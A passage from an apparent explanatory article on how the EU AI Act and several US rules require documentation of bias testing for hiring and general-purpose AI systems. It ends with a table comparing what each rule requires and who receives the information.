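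The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, along with some systems for credit, insurance and public services. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Their technical documentation must describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include test logs and signed, dated test reports.

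The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems could cover nearly everything an outsider would need to recalculate a result, but it goes to regulators on request and not to the public. Businesses that use the system get instructions, which must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The Act doesn't prescribe a sample size or a control condition, so complete documentation could still describe a poor test. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

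Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their testing and its results for the EU's AI Office. The documentation must include their methods for detecting identifiable biases in their data, where applicable. The documentation isn't public. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the requirement.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Prompts | Controls | Sample sizes | Scoring | Raw answers | Who receives the information |
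|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Only if the agency asks for the method in enough detail | Not required | Not required | Only if the agency asks | Not required | The agency |
| FTC proposal | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Users, who learn of the system's undisclosed goals |
| Local Law 144 | Not required | Not required | Applicants per group | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Not required | The public |
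| Colorado, from 2027 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Businesses, which learn of known limitations, and rejected applicants, who can request the version |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing procedures and main features of the test data | Not prescribed | No minimum | Metrics for discriminatory effects | Test logs, which may contain them | Regulators on request |
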